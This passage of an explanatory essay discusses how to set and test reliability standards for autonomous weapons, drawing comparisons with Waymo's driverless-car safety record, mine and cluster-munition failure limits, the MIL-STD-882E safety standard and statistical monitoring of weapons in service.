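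Even 127 million miles were too few to compare deaths, because at the rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have caused only one or two over that distance. Injuries are more common, so they can be compared sooner, and they are a reasonable guide to deaths because similar crashes cause both. Armed forces could likewise count near misses, such as each time a weapon in an exercise locked on to a civilian vehicle before a person stopped it.

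Waymo's record supports the general claim that a machine can make fewer dangerous mistakes than people at a task people find difficult. It also shows that a good average safety record can hide a flaw that many machines share. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some of them had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. No child had been hurt, so the problem did not show up in the injury figures.

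Driverless cars differ from weapons in ways that limit the comparison. Waymo chooses the cities where its cars drive, maps them beforehand and can keep the cars off the road in bad weather. An army can choose where to send a weapon, but the enemy also influences where and when the fighting happens. Enemy soldiers will also try to make the weapon fail, whereas other drivers rarely try to make a driverless car crash. A car can usually brake when its software cannot interpret a situation, but an air-defence battery that stops firing may let a missile through.

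Driverless cars and autonomous weapons differ even more in the data available. Driverless cars cover millions of miles in ordinary traffic before they are widely used, but a weapon cannot collect combat experience in peacetime. Police, insurers and hospitals record road crashes, and officials estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records in war, so there is no human error rate to compare with a weapon's. Investigators could in theory estimate the weapon's own rate by checking what autonomous drones had hit, though they would have to do much of that work behind enemy lines. If they checked 10,000 drones and found no wrongful attack, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

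The analogy is strongest for weapons with a narrow task in a controlled setting, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and weakest for weapons that look for people in a town. Crews can test the ship's guns against thousands of recorded flights, and the objects the guns must spare, mainly aircraft, are few and follow known patterns.

### Reliability standards

US policy requires autonomous weapons to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but does not set a maximum error rate, though a government could demand one. States have already agreed on maximum failure rates for some mines under the convention in which they are now discussing autonomous weapons. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires armed forces to design anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery so that at most 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days,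 and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, show how such a standard can fail. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bombs unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it did not want to give up its older stocks before it had replacements. Tests can also mislead. Armies that bought the Israeli M85 bomblet cited failure rates of around 1 per cent in tests, but a 2007 study led by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, found that about 10 per cent had failed in southern Lebanon in 2006. The M85 had only to explode or destroy itself. An autonomous weapon also has to recognise targets, so its results could easily differ more between the test range and the battlefield.

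Engineers already set stricter limits for worse accidents. The Pentagon's general safety standard for equipment, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by severity and likelihood. Under the standard, an accident is "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million over the life of an item. Evaluators would need three million trials without an accident to show this by testing alone. The standard therefore also requires engineers to analyse the design, and to examine software more thoroughly the more control it has over something dangerous. This analysis works well for a program whose rules engineers can read, but less well for a neural network.

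A standard for autonomous weapons could be tied to damage potential in the same way. Suppose a government accepts an average of one wrongful attack per 100 missions. A drone with one warhead can make only one wrongful attack, so its targeting may fail once in 100 missions, and 300 test missions without a failure would be enough to show that it meets the standard. A group of 20 identical drones with four missiles each could make 80 wrongful attacks if they all failed together. The standard would allow such a failure only once in 8,000 missions, and evaluators would need 24,000 missions without one. An army that could not run so many tests could reduce the number of missiles or require a person to approve any shots after the first two.

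Others propose the performance of a competent soldier as the standard, as Arkin's argument implies. One advantage is that the limit adjusts to the difficulty of the task, since soldiers also make more mistakes in fog or in a crowd. But someone must first measure the soldiers' error rate and decide how certain the comparison must be. A weapon with an estimated error rate slightly below the soldiers' may well be worse than they are. A cautious government would require the top of the plausible range for the weapon's error rate to be below the bottom of the range for the soldiers'.

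International proposals are less specific. In Small Wars Journal, the researcher Gerald Mako wants the United States to promote common standards for testing, evaluation and accountability instead of a total ban. He expects adversaries to ignore a ban. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for incident reports and forensic investigations of autonomous strikes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz favours a binding treaty, and objects that nobody can verify what a jammed drone detected or attacked.

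Monitoring in service can catch some flaws that testing missed. Suppose a weapon enters service with a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the claim is true, four or more wrongful attacks in the first 1,000 opportunities would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. A government could decide beforehand to withdraw the weapon after the fourth wrongful attack, or after the first if the same flaw could affect many copies at once. Commanders would then be under pressure to record doubtful attacks as successes, so someone outside their chain of command would have to investigate a random sample of the attacks recorded as successes.
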